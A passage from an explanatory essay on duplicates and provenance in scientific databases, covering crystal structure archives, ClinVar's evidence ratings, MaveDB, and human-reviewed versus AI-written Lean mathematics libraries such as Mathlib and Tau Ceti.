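No distance has changed by more than 0.005 Å. For real crystals, the program matches the lists from the two structures to make the overall difference as small as possible. If that difference is below 0.01 Å, the structures count as near-duplicates. The lists are called invariants because they don't depend on the choice of unit cell.

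The method deliberately ignores which elements the atoms are. Kurlin argues that two chemically different crystals should never have exactly the same geometry, since replacing one metal with another changes the distances between atoms at least slightly. If two files give the same positions for different elements, somebody may have copied the numbers.

According to the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Data Science exposed thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, this approach found thousands of entries with identical coordinates. The abstract discusses databases including GNoME and the Protein Data Bank. Kurlin's work identified 8,343 near-duplicates in the CSD, or 0.62% of the database.

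The CSD's curators, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, replied in *Duplicate Dilemma* in February 2026 that near-duplicates are to be expected in an archive of experiments, because scientists repeat measurements. One early paper reported six measurements of the same compound, at different temperatures and X-ray wavelengths. About 67,000 of the CSD's 1,259,000 compound families, or 5%, have more than one entry. Near-duplicates can also arise when researchers build a new model from old data, and the curators then link the two entries. Saulius Gražulis, who maintains the COD, similarly described a structure published in two journals as "a historical fact, which we preserve".

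The curators accept that some duplicates are a problem. Kurlin's group had reported five pairs with matching coordinates for different compounds. In one pair, europium had replaced samarium, and nearly every number was the same to the last decimal place. Johnson and colleagues say investigations led to three structures being corrected or retracted. Kurlin counts only two retracted papers and complains that the researchers behind two other pairs ignored the journals' requests. The fifth pair seems to have an innocent explanation, since the original 1976 paper stated that the positions in its platinum and palladium compounds were not significantly different.

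I find the CSD curators' main argument convincing. The figure of 8,343 includes legitimate repeats, so it doesn't measure misconduct or poor curation. Identical coordinates for different elements are much harder to explain and deserve investigation even if rare. Johnson and colleagues wrote that they had asked Kurlin for the full list of near-duplicates. Kurlin replied that a list had been public since June 2022.

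The curators' defence doesn't apply to GNoME, because nobody measured its crystals. Its search may have reached the same structure from different starting points, which would make the count of new crystals too high. Duplicates from any source can also end up in both training and test data. The CSD offers subsets with one "best representative" of each crystal form, which avoids most of this problem.

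### Stars and evidence in ClinVar

Genetics databases store computed scores separately from the clinical record, but laboratories mix the two when they use the scores. ClinVar keeps each laboratory's submission and combines the submissions into an overall result rated from zero to four stars.

| Stars | Who supports the classification |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A clinical practice guideline |
| 3 | A recognised expert panel |
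| 2 | At least two submitters who gave their criteria and agree |
| 1 | One submitter who gave criteria, or several who disagree |
| 0 | No submitter who gave criteria |

The stars describe how thoroughly people reviewed a classification, not the kind of evidence they used. Suppose two laboratories each have 5 points of evidence that a variant is harmful, and the same predictor gives each a sixth. Both will call the variant likely pathogenic, and it will receive two stars. The agreement looks like independent confirmation, although both classifications depended on the same computed score.

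To find this out, a user has to open the individual submissions. These record the disease, the date of the last evaluation and how the submitter collected the data, such as through clinical testing or from the literature. Many laboratories also explain their reasoning in comments, which vary a lot in detail. ClinGen's expert panels publish the evidence codes they applied, so a researcher can remove PP3 or BP4, the codes for computer predictions, and see whether the classification would change. Three-star variants, which these panels have reviewed, are therefore much better for testing predictors than two-star ones, but there are far fewer of them.

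MaveDB holds results from assays that measure thousands of variants at once. It stores a score for each variant and often the underlying sequencing counts, which let other researchers recalculate the scores. Some research groups also upload versions in which a machine-learning model has filled in missing measurements or adjusted noisy ones. Anyone using MaveDB to test a predictor should leave these versions out, or the test will partly compare one model with another.

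Predictors' scores are kept outside ClinVar. DeepMind publishes AlphaMissense's scores as separate tables, and the dbNSFP database collects scores from many predictors. A score therefore enters ClinVar only when a laboratory counts it as evidence. Keeping predictions apart from experimental results then depends on how well the laboratory documents its decision.

### Human-reviewed and AI-written mathematics libraries

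Mathematicians need separate libraries because Lean's kernel keeps out false proofs but can't check whether the definitions are right or whether anyone will be able to reuse the code.

Maintainers must approve every addition to Mathlib, Lean's main library, and its main version can't contain any `sorry` placeholders for missing proofs. The contribution guide allows AI tools, but contributors must disclose them and understand all the code they submit. According to the guide, AI-written code fell short of the library's standards "by a large margin" as of March 2026. Reviewers also had a long queue, with almost 2,000 proposed changes open in September 2025.

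Tau Ceti is a separate library in which AI models write all the mathematics. People decide what it should cover and write the review rules, but AI models carry out the reviews. Under these rules, the models must look for statements that don't match the intended mathematics and for theorems that are true only because they cover no cases. The project has switched off automatic reviews for now, so contributors start them by hand.

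Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib and follows its design decisions, but never sends code back to it. Mathlib's contributors can adopt parts of Tau Ceti if they are willing to rework them. This arrangement protects Mathlib much as the 2006 rule protects the PDB.

The project describes AI-written definitions as untrustworthy at first. It hopes to build trust in them by using them to prove more theorems, though a definition that is slightly too broad could still pass this test. According to Xena, the library already contains Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups.

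A reader who finds a theorem therefore needs to know which libraries its statement depends on. Tao (2026) announced *Palomar*, a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics that records a fixed version of the code, the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the reviewers' comments. Users can filter for results that rely only on Mathlib. Palomar also accepts results that use the Tau Ceti library, but only tagged versions of it.

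Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository contains a different type of entry: statements written in Lean, mostly without proofs. The proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture was submitted to this repository. Contributors label each statement, for example as an open research problem or a solved one. These labels can go out of date, as the list of open Erdős problems did. But publishing a statement in advance makes it harder to change the problem to fit a proof.

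Most of the unproved statements end in `sorry`, so Lean's list of axioms will show whether a later proof relies on one, even indirectly. Crystal and protein databases have no comparable way to trace a prediction through a model trained on it.
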